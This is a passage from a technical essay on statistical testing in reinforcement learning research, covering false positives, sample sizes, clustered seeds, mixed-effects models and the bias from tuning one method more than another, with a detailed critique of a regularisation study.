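| A2C | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 3.80 | 0.0002 | 0.00 |
| TRPO | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 1.20 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| PPO | −0.03 | −0.03 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| SAC | −0.15 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.28 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| All four | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 2.56 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The agreement is close enough to show how the published test works: it treats every run as a separate observation.

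A statistically significant difference can be small. With 500 scores per method, any difference above about 0.11 is significant. Entropy's lead of 0.14 over the baseline is only 0.16 standard deviations. If the scores are roughly normal, a randomly chosen entropy score beats a randomly chosen baseline score about 55% of the time. L2's lead of 0.43 over the baseline gives a $t$ of nearly 8.

### How often the test is wrong

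Welch's test assumes that returns are normally distributed, but in reinforcement learning they often are not. One way to check how much this affects the test is to run a single algorithm many times, randomly split the runs into two groups, and test the groups against each other. Any significant difference is a false positive, since both groups come from the same algorithm.

*How Many Random Seeds?* measures false positives by repeatedly splitting 42 runs of DDPG on HalfCheetah into two groups of equal size, from 2 to 21 runs each. It compares Welch's test with a bootstrap test, which resamples the observed runs with replacement to estimate how much the difference in means varies. With fewer than ten runs per group, the bootstrap test found a difference about 10% of the time at a nominal 5% level. Welch's test was closer to 5% but still slightly above it. The tutorial also reports a case in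 which Welch's test gave p = 0.031 for two groups of five runs of the same DDPG code. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats these rates as a warning specific to that experiment, not as a general ranking of tests. That seems right, since they come from one algorithm on one task, and every split reuses the same 42 runs.

In a similar experiment, *GEP-PG* (2018) compared groups of 20 runs, drawn 1000 times from 40 runs of DDPG on HalfCheetah and on a simple car-driving task. The t-test found no significant differences, and the paper concludes that 20 seeds are enough to counter the effect of chance. But a 5% test should find about 50 significant differences in 1000 random splits, whatever the group size. Finding none suggests that something made the groups too alike, perhaps that they shared runs. Extra seeds mainly increase a test's power and don't push the false positive rate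 of a sound test below its nominal level.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, examined six tests on a wider range of data. They drew samples from a normal distribution, a log-normal one (skewed, with a long upper tail) and a bimodal one (two equal peaks). They paired these in various combinations, sometimes doubling the standard deviation of the second. They also sampled real returns from 192 runs of SAC and 192 of TD3, a successor to DDPG, on HalfCheetah. To measure false positives, they aligned the centres of the two distributions (the means or the medians, depending on the test) and counted how often each test still found a difference.

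| Test | How it works | False positives at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| Welch | Compares means | Near 5% in most cases; about 7 to 10% in some with skewed data |
| Student | Compares means, assuming equal variances | Slightly above Welch |
| Bootstrap | Resamples the runs | Far too many with small samples; not advised below 50 runs |
| Permutation | Shuffles the method labels | Too many below 5 runs; not advised below 10 |
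| Mann–Whitney | Ranks all runs together and compares the ranks | Above 10% for bimodal data with unequal spread; very high for skewed against symmetric data |
| Ranked t-test | Applies a t-test to the ranks | Like Mann–Whitney, and also too many at very small sizes |

The last two rows may be surprising, because textbooks often recommend rank tests for data that are not normal. When Colas and colleagues compared a skewed distribution with a symmetric one, the false positive rate of the rank tests grew with sample size. They explain that more and more runs fall in the long tail and take the top ranks. A more basic reason is that these are tests of whether a random run of A beats a random run of B more than half the time. If the shapes differ, this can be true even when the medians are equal, and more data makes the test more likely to detect it. Whether that result is an error depends on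 whether the experimenter wanted to compare medians or to know which variant wins more often.

Rank tests do well when both methods' scores have the same skewed distribution shape. For two log-normal distributions half a standard deviation apart, with 50 runs each, the Mann–Whitney test detected the difference 96% of the time, compared with 72% for Welch's test.

Colas and colleagues recommend Welch's test with a stricter significance level, such as 0.01, to keep the real false positive rate below 5%. The stricter level protects against moderate departures from normality but requires more runs.

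### How many runs a difference needs

The number of runs depends on the *relative effect* $\varepsilon$, which is the true difference between the means divided by the standard deviation of the returns. With $N$ runs per method, the standard error is $\sqrt{2/N}$ standard deviations. For 80% power, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 to reach the significance threshold, and another 0.84 so that 80% of experiments end up beyond it. Setting $\varepsilon = 2.8\sqrt{2/N}$ and solving for $N$ gives

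$$N\approx\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{\varepsilon^2}\approx\frac{15.7}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Halving the effect therefore quadruples the required number of runs. The estimate of 99 seeds in *What Broke & Why* comes from this formula. With the same seed-to-seed spread of five percentage points, a gain of three points needs 44 seeds per method and a gain of five points needs 16.

The formula treats the standard deviation as known, so it is slightly too optimistic for small samples. The table also gives exact values for the t-test and the simulated power of Welch's test on normal data.

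| Relative effect | Formula | Exact | Simulated power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | 64 | 69% with 50 runs, 94% with 100 |
| 1 | 16 | 17 | 55% with 10 runs, 86% with 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 77% with 5 runs, 99% with 10 |

Colas and colleagues recommend two different sets of sample sizes. In their results section, they recommend more than 50 runs for an effect of 0.5, close to 20 for an effect of 1 and a bit more than 10 for an effect of 2. In their guidelines, they recommend about 100, about 20, and 5 to 10. The guidelines reflect the sizes they simulated, which included 5, 10, 50 and 100 runs but nothing between 5 and 10 or between 50 and 100. "About 100" is therefore the first tested size that was large enough for an effect of 0.5, and the real requirement is 64. The "bit more than 10" for an effect of 2 looks like a slip, because power at 10 runs was already 99%.

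A second problem, in their comparison of SAC and TD3, is that the first four column headings in the table of results appear to be in the wrong order. The column headed "Welch" starts with zero power at two runs per method, as the ranked t-test does in every other table, and the column headed "Mann–Whitney" looks like the results for Student's test. SAC was better by 0.93 standard deviations in the mean and 0.80 in the median. According to the text, tests of the mean need 10 to 15 runs to detect this difference, and tests of the median about five more, but the formula gives 18 runs for an effect of 0.93. With the headings corrected, Welch's test has 64% power at 10 runs, 78% at 15 and 84% at 20, which fits the formula, and the rank tests are the ones that need only 10 to 15 runs.

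#### Pilot studies

The formula requires the standard deviation, which experimenters usually estimate from a small pilot study. An estimate from five runs is 6% too low on average, and an underestimate of 40% is not unusual. *How Many Random Seeds?* gives an example of such an underestimate for an effect of 0.9. The calculated number of runs is 17 with the correct standard deviation but only 7 with the underestimate. The tutorial recommends at least 20 pilot runs, and more runs in the final experiment than the calculated number.

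Another reason for caution about the tutorial's figures is that they use the threshold for a one-sided test, which can detect a difference in one direction only, while the p-value of 0.10 in the DDPG example is two-sided. The tutorial reports 81% power to detect a difference of 1382 with ten runs. A two-sided test has about 70% power with ten runs and needs 13 to reach 80%.

The planned difference should be the smallest one that would matter in practice, not the one observed in the pilot, because a pilot of five runs can easily give twice or half the true difference. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that power computed after the experiment from the observed difference always rises with that difference, so it adds nothing to the p-value.

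#### Power by simulation

When the returns are far from normal, researchers can estimate power by resampling the runs they have. Henderson and colleagues multiplied one set of returns by 1.25, drew many samples from the original and the scaled returns, and counted how often the difference was significant. A few runs were enough to detect the 25% gain in stable cases such as TRPO on Hopper, but often not in less stable ones.

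*Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) uses the same idea to explain why a Mann–Whitney test with five seeds showed no significant difference between the proposed method and its rivals in one noisy environment. In a simulation that multiplied the rivals' scores by 1.5, five seeds were enough to detect the difference only 33% of the time, ten seeds 69% and fifteen 84%. The real differences were significant with fifteen seeds (p < 0.002). Because the simulation can only reuse the five observed scores, it will overestimate power if they happen to include no rare failures.

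The choice of score can matter as much as the number of seeds, because reducing each run to a pass or a fail discards most of its information. In *Memory or a Clock?*, detecting a ten-point difference between two kinds of network takes 93 seeds if each run is scored only on whether it learned the task, but 11 are enough if the score is the final success rate. Detecting a five-point difference with the pass-or-fail score takes 369 seeds.

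### Does the shape of the scores matter?

In an appendix, Liu and colleagues respond at length to the possible objection that their scores may not be normal. Their main argument is a theorem about $n$ independent scores drawn from each of two distributions with equal means. Whatever the shapes of those distributions, the distribution of Welch's $t$ approaches the standard normal as $n$ grows.

The proof has two main steps, which Slutsky's theorem combines. First, as the number of scores grows, the sample variances approach the true variances, so the denominator of $t$ becomes a close estimate of the true standard error. Second, by the central limit theorem, the mean of many independent scores is approximately normal even when the scores themselves are not, and so is the difference between two such means. According to the appendix, 30 or more scores per method are therefore enough to read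 the p-value from the normal curve.

At the sampled settings, each method has 50 scores per base algorithm on the easy tasks and 75 on the hard ones, or 125 per base algorithm and 500 overall. At the default settings with five seeds, each method has only 15 scores per base algorithm on the easy tasks, which is below the appendix's minimum. The team's rerun with ten seeds raises this to 30.

The number 30 is a rule of thumb and not part of the theorem, which applies only in the limit as $n$ grows. How quickly the normal curve becomes accurate depends on the shape of the data. In simulations by Colas and colleagues, Welch's test had a false positive rate of about 7% for log-normal data with unequal spread, even with 50 runs per method. With several hundred independent scores, though, the shape would rarely matter much. Standardising and clipping also limit how extreme a z-score can be.

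The appendix supports the argument with quantile–quantile plots. Each plot shows one method's sorted scores against the values expected from a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation. If the scores are normally distributed, the points lie on a straight line. Liu and colleagues' points lie close to a straight line for both the regularised runs and the baseline.

So the normality assumption is probably not the main problem. The theorem also requires the scores to be independent, which a quantile–quantile plot cannot check. Copying every score five times would leave the plot's shape unchanged but more than double $t$. Independence is a reasonable assumption for runs that differ only in their seed, but much less so for 500 scores that share tasks and hyperparameter settings.

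### The upside-down cheetah

In an experiment by Henderson's team, two groups of five identical TRPO runs on HalfCheetah looked significantly different. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to runs in which the cheetah ends up on its head, with returns below 2200 instead of above 4000. By chance, one group of five may contain four upright runs and another only one.

Suppose upright runs score 4500, upside-down runs score 2000, and both are equally likely. If we compare two groups of five runs, about 7% of the time one group will have at least four upright runs and the other at most one. If one has exactly four and the other exactly one, their means are 4000 and 2500. Welch's test gives only t = 2.12 and p = 0.07 for this gap, because mixing the two kinds of run also makes the spread within each group large. The mixture can therefore explain learning curves that lie far apart, but this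 split would not produce a significant difference in final returns.

The 42 DDPG runs in *How Many Random Seeds?* also seem to fall into two clusters, which gives the explanation some independent support. The explanation fits Henderson's own TRPO results less well. In another experiment by that team, TRPO averaged 1254 on HalfCheetah, with a 95% interval from 999 to 1464, so probably none of those runs passed 4000. But they lasted two million steps instead of five million, and the ten runs in the seed experiment may have gone differently.

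Liu and colleagues add that other tasks fluctuate much less, citing Henderson's intervals for PPO, which are about 2200 points wide on HalfCheetah and 800 on Walker. But in the same table, DDPG's interval on Hopper runs from 607 to 2370 and ACKTR's on Walker from 1246 to 3235. Neither algorithm is among the four in the main regularisation study, but these intervals show that five runs can mislead on tasks other than HalfCheetah.

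The team's last argument is that HalfCheetah does not affect the conclusions, because no regulariser "improved" on the baseline there. They count a regulariser as an improvement only if its mean return minus one standard deviation exceeds the baseline's mean, which is nearly impossible when runs fall into two clusters. In the round-number example, a regulariser that raised the share of upright runs from half to four fifths would have a mean of 4000 and a standard deviation of 1118. The difference, 2882, is below the baseline's mean of 3250. The lack of improvements is therefore weak evidence that regularisation does nothing on HalfCheetah. The comparison at sampled settings avoids this problem because its five tasks do not include HalfCheetah.

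## How many independent results there are

Liu and colleagues treat each method's 500 scores at the sampled settings as independent. But scores from the same cell share a task and a setting, and many cells share one or the other. Data grouped like this are *clustered*. If a regulariser suits one task, all its scores on that task are higher, so the 500 scores contain less information than 500 independent ones would.

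### Runs, cells, settings and tasks

With five seeds per cell, each method has the following numbers of results (dropout has none for TRPO).

| | One base algorithm | All four |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 125 | 500 |
| Cells | 25 | 100 |
| Hyperparameter settings | 5 | 20 |
| Tasks | 5 | 5 |

Pooling the base algorithms adds runs, cells and settings, but no tasks.

*Pseudoreplication* is ecologists' term for counting repeated measurements of one unit as separate units. Someone who weighs five rats 100 times each has 500 numbers but knows the weights of only five rats. Extra seeds can have the same effect. Liu and colleagues doubled the seeds at the default settings, which gave them twice as many scores on the easy tasks, but they still had only three easy tasks.

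Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026) handle a similar problem well in *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*. They train agents in environments whose rules change permanently after a hidden sequence of events. For each method, they train 50 agents and test each agent on 50 episodes. With one method, the change occurs in 42.2% of the 2500 episodes. If the episodes were independent, the 95% interval would be about ±2 percentage points. But half of the agents trigger the change in most of their episodes, and 16 of the 50 rarely do. If every agent triggered it either always or never, the interval would be ±14 points. Corazza and colleagues therefore compute their intervals by resampling the 50 seeds, not the 2500 episodes.

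The *design effect* measures how much clustering costs. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between two scores of one method from the same cell. With $n$ seeds per cell, the variance of the method's mean is

$$1+(n-1)\rho$$

times what it would be for independent scores. At $\rho=0$ the factor is 1. At $\rho=1$ it is $n$, and extra seeds add nothing.

Entropy regularisation led the baseline by 0.14, with a t-statistic of about 2.6. If $\rho$ is 0.5 for both methods, five seeds per cell give a design effect of 3, so the 500 scores carry only as much information as 167 independent ones. The t-statistic then falls by a factor of $\sqrt3$ to about 1.5, and the p-value rises from 0.01 to 0.14. A correlation of just 0.18 would raise the p-value above 0.05. L2's lead would hold up under this correction even at $\rho=1$, where its t-statistic would fall from nearly 8 to 3.5.

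The published tables do not include $\rho$, but two results suggest that it matters. In *DECoVaC*, Boquet, Delisle and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers at randomly sampled hyperparameter settings. The variance in accuracy was 0.00179 between settings, 0.00003 between seeds and 0.00043 for everything else, so two runs at the same setting had a correlation of about 0.79. That correlation is for raw accuracy. It is probably lower for z-scores, because standardising within each cell removes effects shared by all methods. Liu and colleagues' test of average ranks averages the returns over seeds first, so it counts each cell once. For entropy against the baseline, it gives p = 0.10 instead of 0.01, though some of that difference may arise because ranks discard the size of each difference in returns.

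### The parts of a difference

The design effect deals with seeds that share a cell, but not with cells that share a task or a setting. For those, it helps to split the difference between two methods into parts. Take a single base algorithm, and let $d_{he}$ be the true difference between methods A and B at setting $h$ on task $e$:

$$d_{he}=\delta+a_h+b_e+c_{he}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the average effect over all settings and tasks of interest. The part $a_h$ varies by setting. For example, L2 might help more at high learning rates, whatever the task. The part $b_e$ varies by task, so L2 might help on Humanoid at every setting. The part $c_{he}$ is specific to one combination of setting and task. These three parts have variances $V_h$, $V_e$ and $V_{he}$, and $V_s$ is the variance between seeds for one method in one cell.

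An experimenter with $H$ settings, $E$ tasks and $S$ seeds per cell estimates $\delta$ by the average difference $\bar D$. As in the earlier formula for a single task, the sampled settings contribute $V_h/H$ to its variance and the seed noise contributes $2V_s/(HES)$, now with $HES$ runs per method. The average of $E$ values of $b_e$ contributes $V_e/E$, and the $HE$ combinations contribute $V_{he}/(HE)$. If the parts are independent, their variances add:

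$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar D)=\frac{V_h}{H}+\frac{V_e}{E}+\frac{V_{he}}{HE}+\frac{2V_s}{HES}.$$

In an invented example on the z-score scale, $H$, $E$ and $S$ are all 5, with $V_h=0.1$, $V_e=0.2$, $V_{he}=0.1$ and $V_s=0.4$. The variance is

$$0.02+0.04+0.004+0.0064=0.0704,$$

so the true standard error for new settings and tasks is about 0.27. More than half of the variance comes from having only five tasks.

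Welch's test calculates its standard error from only the spread of each method's 125 scores. If the two methods contribute equally and independently to the varying parts, each method's scores have a variance of $0.4+(0.1+0.2+0.1)/2=0.6$. The standard error is then $\sqrt{2\times0.6/125}$, or about 0.10. This is too small by a factor of 2.7 for conclusions about new settings and tasks, but slightly too large for conclusions about the tested ones.

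| Claim about A and B | Terms that count | True standard error | False positives of Welch's test at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested settings, tested tasks | $V_s$ | 0.08 | 2% |
| New settings, tested tasks | $V_h, V_{he}, V_s$ | 0.17 | 27% |
| New settings, new tasks | all | 0.27 | 47% |

Whether a published p-value is sound therefore depends on the claim it supports. In their appendix, Liu and colleagues define the quantity under test as an average over the tested tasks and settings. Their p-values are somewhat conservative for claims about that average. But the abstract calls the findings robust to changes in hyperparameters, which most readers will take to include settings outside the 20 in the experiment. The p-values are too small to support that broader claim.

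Pooling the four base algorithms can make the problem worse. Suppose each task shifts the difference between A and B by the same amount under all four. Pooling then gives 500 runs per method, but the true standard error for new settings and tasks falls only to 0.22, because there are still five tasks. Welch's standard error halves to 0.05, so its false positive rate rises from 47% to 66%.

### More settings or more seeds

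The number of seeds appears only in the last term of the variance formula, and that term depends on the total number of runs. Using fewer seeds and more settings, with the same total number of runs, leaves that term unchanged and shrinks two of the others. The table compares three designs for the invented example, all with five tasks.

| Settings × seeds per cell | Runs per method | Standard error, new settings on tested tasks | Standard error, new settings and tasks |
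|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 125 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| 25 × 1 | 125 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| 5 × 100 | 2500 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

For comparing variants across the distribution the hyperparameters were sampled from, 25 settings with one seed each are better than five settings with five seeds each. They are also better than five settings with 100 seeds each, which take 20 times as many runs. For comparing variants on the tested settings alone, the two designs with 25 runs are equally precise.

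With one seed per cell, the experimenter cannot tell seed noise from the effect of a particular combination of task and setting, or say which method is better in any one cell. Neither is necessary for estimating the average difference and its standard error, but both matter to someone who wants to know when a regulariser helps.

A new setting may also cost more than the runs it adds. Liu and colleagues tuned the strength of each regulariser for the sampled settings, usually choosing among four values. Let $c$ be the cost of preparing one setting, measured in seeds: a cost of 1 equals one extra run on every task. For new settings on the tested tasks, the best number of seeds per cell is

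$$S=\sqrt{c\,\frac{2V_s/E}{V_h+V_{he}/E}}.$$

If preparing a setting takes no work, the best choice under the formula is the minimum of one seed. If preparing each setting takes as much work as running four seeds, the example gives $S\approx2.3$, so two or three seeds per cell would be sensible and five would still be too many.

### Averaging before testing

The simplest remedy for clustered seeds is to average them, leaving one score per method in each cell. In the invented example, a Welch's test on 25 cell averages instead of 125 runs has a standard error of 0.15. Averaging lowers the false positive rate from 27% to 8% for new settings on the tested tasks, and from 47% to 26% for new settings and tasks. Both rates are still above 5% because the 25 cells come from only five settings and five tasks.

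The experimenter can remove the rest of the problem by averaging further, until there is one number for each unit the claim is about. For a claim about new settings on the tested tasks, the unit is the setting. The experimenter takes the difference between A and B in every cell, averages the differences over tasks within each setting, and runs an ordinary t-test on those averages. This is practical for Liu and colleagues' study, which has 20 settings. If the invented variances applied to that study, the standard error would be about 0.09, so L2's lead of 0.43 would be 4.9 standard errors and entropy's lead of 0.14 would be 1.6.

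For a claim about new tasks, the unit is the task, and there are five. The published averages put a limit on how strong this evidence can be. At the sampled settings, L2's lead over the baseline averages 0.00 on the two easy tasks and 0.72 on the three hard ones. In the best case for L2, the lead is identical on all tasks within each group, so the five values are 0, 0, 0.72, 0.72 and 0.72. Their mean is 0.43 and their standard deviation 0.39, so

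$$t=\frac{0.43}{0.39/\sqrt5}\approx2.4,$$

with 4 degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.07. Any further variation between tasks would increase the standard deviation and lower $t$. The t-statistic of nearly 8 thus becomes 2.4 at most when the claim extends to new tasks with a similar mix of difficulty.

Five tasks are too few to support a strong general claim when the effect of L2 differs this much between them, though L2 may still have helped on the tested tasks. If two methods are equally good, each is equally likely to lead on each task, and the chance that the same method leads on all five is 2/32, or 0.06. An exact test that uses only which method leads on each task therefore cannot reach the 5% level with five tasks.

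#### What pairing removes

A test on differences within cells is a *paired* test. Pairing helps when something raises or lowers both methods together, because the shared part cancels. If both methods' scores have variance $\sigma^2$ and the two scores in a pair have correlation $r$, the variance of their difference is

$$2\sigma^2(1-r).$$

Pairing by setting can remove much of the variance from a comparison of raw returns. In Boquet and colleagues' data, 79% of the variance in accuracy lay between settings. If two methods reacted to those settings in the same way, comparing them at the same setting would remove all of that variance. Pairing z-scores by cell helps less, because standardising within each cell has already removed most of the variation the methods share.

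### Do shared seeds make runs alike?

Experimenters can also pair by seed, running both methods with seed 1, then both with seed 2, and so on. Patterson and colleagues recommend this because a seed may put the agent in a difficult starting position, which holds back both methods. *Blocked Cross-Validation* (2023) applies the same principle to hyperparameter tuning outside reinforcement learning. It evaluates every setting with the same set of seeds and treats each seed as a block, with an effect common to all settings.

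Two agents run with the same seed can still get different random events. Patterson and colleagues describe two agents with networks of different sizes, where each agent shares one random number generator with its environment. Initializing the larger network uses more random numbers, so the generator is in a different state when the environment draws a starting position, and the agents start in different places. Using separate generators for the agent and the environment solves this.

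Shared random seeds keep the runs alike only briefly. An unregularised network and one with L2 regularisation can begin with identical weights in identical environments, but their weights differ after the first update, and the agents soon choose different actions and reach different states. From then on, the same random number may help one agent and hurt the other.

Corazza and colleagues' experiments show how little correlation between runs with the same seed may remain by the end of training. They used the same 50 seeds for every method and based their comparisons on the differences between runs with the same seed. On a simulated therapy task, their method had a final return of 83.6 (95% interval 83.5 to 83.8), and a rival method that was given the hidden sequence from the start had 83.7 (83.6 to 83.9). The paired interval for the difference is ±0.2, close to the interval of about ±0.21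 expected if the runs were unrelated.

The paper reports 12 such comparisons of final returns. On average, the paired intervals are about 7% narrower than they would be if the runs were unrelated, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.14. Rounding to one decimal place could account for much of this difference. Boquet and colleagues found a similarly weak effect in classifiers, where the seed number explained only 1.4% of the variance in accuracy.

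Pairing also reduces the degrees of freedom, which matters when there are few seeds. With five seeds per method, Welch's test has up to 8 degrees of freedom and a paired test has 4, so the threshold for significance rises from 2.31 to 2.78 standard errors. Pairing by seed in a single cell therefore helps only if the correlation exceeds about 0.31. With 50 seeds the rise in the threshold is negligible, and pairing is worth doing even for a small gain.

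Reusing the same five seeds in every cell carries a different risk. If seed 3 gives better results everywhere, that advantage does not average out over cells. With Boquet and colleagues' figures, five reused seeds would contribute $0.0000309/5$, or about 0.000006, to the variance of one method's mean over 25 cells, while the remaining noise, averaged over 125 runs, would contribute only 0.000003. A small seed effect can therefore add more variance to the mean than much larger per-run noise. The seed effect cancels in the comparison if it is the same for both methods, but an experimenter can avoid relying on that by using new seeds in every cell and sharing them only between methods.

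### Mixed-effects models

Averaging is easy when every cell has the same number of runs. A *mixed-effects model* handles clustered data more generally and estimates all the variances at once. In its usual form,

$$\mathbf Y=\mathbf X\boldsymbol\beta+\mathbf Z\mathbf b+\boldsymbol\epsilon,$$

$\mathbf Y$ holds the scores, $\boldsymbol\beta$ the *fixed effects*, $\mathbf b$ the *random effects* and $\boldsymbol\epsilon$ the remaining noise. The matrices $\mathbf X$ and $\mathbf Z$ record which effects apply to which score. *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research* (Hagmann, Meier and Riezler, 2023) defines fixed effects as those that researchers can observe exhaustively, and random effects as a sample from a larger population.

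In the regularisation study, the methods are fixed effects because the question is about those seven. The four base algorithms are also fixed, unless someone wants to generalise to a fifth. The sampled settings are random effects because they represent a whole grid. Tasks are fixed if the claim is about the five tested and random if it is about new ones. *LMEMs for post-hoc analysis of HPO Benchmarking* (2024), which compares algorithms that search for good hyperparameters, treats its tasks as random, using a fixed effect for each algorithm and a random effect for each benchmark.

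Hagmann and colleagues test for a difference between two methods by fitting two models, one that gives both methods the same mean and one that lets the means differ. A model's *likelihood* is the probability density it assigns to the observed data. If the ratio of the first model's likelihood to the second's is close to zero, the data favour a difference.

Their main example compares two text-summarising systems and includes a random effect for each test item, because some texts are harder to summarise than others. One system scored 44.72 and the other 44.15 on a standard measure of overlap with human summaries. The p-value was below 0.0001, although the difference was only a tenth of a standard deviation.

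#### Which effects must vary by method

The choice of random effects determines which variation the test accounts for. Hagmann and colleagues' basic model has one effect per test item, which both systems share. The equivalent for the regularisation study would give each setting and each task one effect, shared by all methods. A shared effect can describe a setting at which every method does badly, but it cancels when the experimenter subtracts one method's results from another's. It can't describe L2 helping at some settings and hurting at others, which is the variation that $V_h$, $V_e$ and $V_{he}$ measure. In the invented example, a model with only shared effects would give a standard error of about 0.09, slightly worse than Welch's 0.10.

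The random effects therefore have to differ between methods. For method $j$, a suitable model is

$$z_{jhes}=\mu+\beta_j+a_{jh}+b_{je}+c_{jhe}+\epsilon_{jhes},$$

where $\beta_j$ is the method's average effect and the next three terms let that effect vary by setting, by task and by their combination. A researcher who wants to generalise only to new settings treats the task terms as fixed.

When every cell has the same number of seeds, simple arithmetic gives nearly the same answer for two methods. Let $s_e^2$ be the variance of the average difference from task to task, $s_h^2$ the variance from setting to setting, and $s_r^2$ the variance left in the cells after removing both sets of averages. Then

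$$\mathrm{SE}^2=\frac{s_h^2}{H}+\frac{s_e^2}{E}-\frac{s_r^2}{HE}.$$

The third term is subtracted because the first two both include the noise in the cells. In the invented example, the three terms average 0.0304, 0.0504 and 0.0104, and 0.0304 + 0.0504 − 0.0104 = 0.0704, which is the true variance.

A model can also handle missing cells, such as those left by a method that crashes at some settings, better than averaging can. It also shows where the uncertainty comes from. If $V_e$ is the largest component, the next experiment needs more tasks.

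#### Too few tasks

Five tasks give a very poor estimate of how much tasks vary, because the variance of five normal values has a relative error of about 71%. Small variances are especially hard to estimate. In studies like the invented example, the estimate of $V_h$ would be zero about 15% of the time, even though its true value is 0.1. The model would then treat the settings as if they made no difference.

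Boquet and colleagues use software that corrects the degrees of freedom with either Satterthwaite's method, which Welch's test uses, or a refinement by Kenward and Roger. They report 9000 training runs, but their comparison of mean accuracies has only 57 denominator degrees of freedom, because runs at the same setting add little independent information.

In the invented example, Satterthwaite's method gives about 5.7 degrees of freedom for generalizing to new settings and tasks. The difference between two methods must then exceed about 0.66 to be significant at the 5% level. With Welch's test on the 125 scores, any difference above 0.19 would be significant. A likelihood-ratio test without a small-sample correction would also be too lenient, because its usual threshold is derived for many groups.

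### Resampling whole settings or tasks

The bootstrap can also account for the clusters. The experimenter draws whole settings with replacement instead of single runs, keeps every score at each drawn setting, and recomputes the average difference. Repeating this many times shows how much the result depends on which settings were drawn. For a claim about new tasks, the experimenter draws whole tasks, and for a claim about both new settings and new tasks, the experimenter draws both in each repetition. Each draw must keep the two methods' scores together to preserve the pairing.

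Bootstrapping over tasks requires no model of the variances, but it still needs enough tasks to draw from. Five tasks allow only 126 different resamples, all made up of the same five tasks. The bootstrap also understates the variance of an average over five tasks by a fifth, and its usual intervals don't account for the uncertainty in that variance. With normal data, a bootstrap over five tasks would show a difference about 15% of the time when none exists, which is much lower than 47% but still three times the nominal rate.

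Corazza and colleagues are in a better position because they have 50 seeds to resample. For the 20 settings in Liu and colleagues' study, resampling within each base algorithm would be a reasonable check on a t-test of the 20 differences. For the five tasks, showing each task's difference is more informative than any interval because readers can see whether a single task accounts for the average.

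## When one side is tuned more than the other

Tuning one method more than the other can make the difference between them too large, whereas clustering affects only its standard error. If an experimenter tries several versions of one method and reports the best, but tries only one version of the other, the first method has an advantage even when the two are equally good.

### What Liu and colleagues tuned

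Every regulariser except batch normalisation has a strength, such as the λ in L2 or the width of the interval in weight clipping. Liu and colleagues tried four strengths each for L2, L1, weight clipping and entropy regularisation. For L2 with the three on-policy algorithms, they tried λ values of 0.00005, 0.0001, 0.0005 and 0.001. At the default settings, they chose the best strength separately for each base algorithm and task, and reported the returns at that strength. The baseline has no strength to tune, so they tested only one configuration of it, compared with four for each of these regularisers.

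Liu and colleagues mention new seeds only once in their appendix on tuning. Returns on HalfCheetah vary a great deal with A2C, TRPO and PPO, so for those three they first found the best strength and then ran it on another five seeds to get the final result. They do not say what they did on the other tasks, or for SAC. The special treatment of HalfCheetah suggests that elsewhere they reported the same runs they had used to choose the strength, but the paper does not confirm this.

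The tuning is less clear for the sampled settings, which do not include HalfCheetah. Liu and colleagues say only that they tuned the strengths over the same ranges. They may have chosen a separate strength for each setting or one for all five settings on a task, and they do not say which seeds they used. It is also unclear whether their ten-seed experiment at the defaults added five seeds to the original five or ran all ten from scratch.

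The baseline had the advantage on three of the nine default tasks. These tasks come from a second simulator, RoboSchool, for which the team's code had no settings, so the team first tuned the unregularised agent there, trying six combinations for A2C and three each for TRPO and SAC. The regularisers then used the settings that suited the baseline. None of these three tasks is in the sampled experiment.

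### How choosing the best inflates a score

Suppose all four strengths have the same true mean return as the baseline, so the regulariser does nothing. Each strength has $n$ independent runs with standard deviation $\sigma$, and its average return therefore varies around the true mean with a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt n$. The experimenter reports the largest of the four averages. The largest of four independent draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.03 on average, so the reported score is too high by about

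$$1.03\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n},$$

or $0.46\sigma$ with five seeds.

In their earlier guide to experiments, Patterson and colleagues call this maximisation bias. If $\bar G_h$ is the average return at setting $h$, then

$$\mathbb E\left[\max_h \bar G_h\right]\ \ge\ \max_h \mathbb E\left[\bar G_h\right].$$

An experimenter can therefore raise an algorithm's reported score just by trying more settings, though the bias grows slowly. With five seeds and equally good settings, it is $0.25\sigma$ for two settings, $0.69\sigma$ for ten and $1.12\sigma$ for a hundred.

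In a single cell, a bias of $0.46\sigma$ is only 0.73 standard errors of the difference, and raises the false positive rate of a t-test from 5% to about 7%. But averaging over cells reduces the noise and not the bias. With 25 cells per base algorithm, each method has 125 runs, and Welch's standard error is $\sigma\sqrt{2/125}$, or $0.126\sigma$. The bias is then 3.6 standard errors, and a useless regulariser would come out significantly better than the baseline more than 97% of the time. With all four base algorithms and 500 runs per method, the bias is 7.3 standard errors, close to the t-statistic of nearly 8 for L2's lead over the baseline.

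The bias in z-scores depends on how much of a method's spread comes from the seeds. The typical standard deviation of a method's scores at the sampled settings was about 0.86. If scores from the same cell have a correlation of 0.5, seeds account for half the variance, or a standard deviation of 0.61, and the bias is 0.28. That is twice entropy regularisation's lead of 0.14 over the baseline, and would reduce L2's lead from 0.43 to 0.15. The bias would be 0.40 with no correlation and zero with perfect correlation. A high correlation reduces selection bias but makes clustering more serious.

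In the earlier round-number HalfCheetah example of upright and upside-down runs, the true mean return is 3250, but the best of four equally effective strengths, with five runs each, averages about 3810. Running the chosen strength on five new seeds, as Liu and colleagues did for HalfCheetah, removes this 560-point bias.

### Why the real bias may be smaller

The calculation assumes that the four strengths have equal true means. If one strength is far better than the rest, it is selected because its true mean is higher, and its score is hardly inflated. If two are so strong that they stop the agent from learning, the selection is only between the other two, and the bias falls to $0.25\sigma$.

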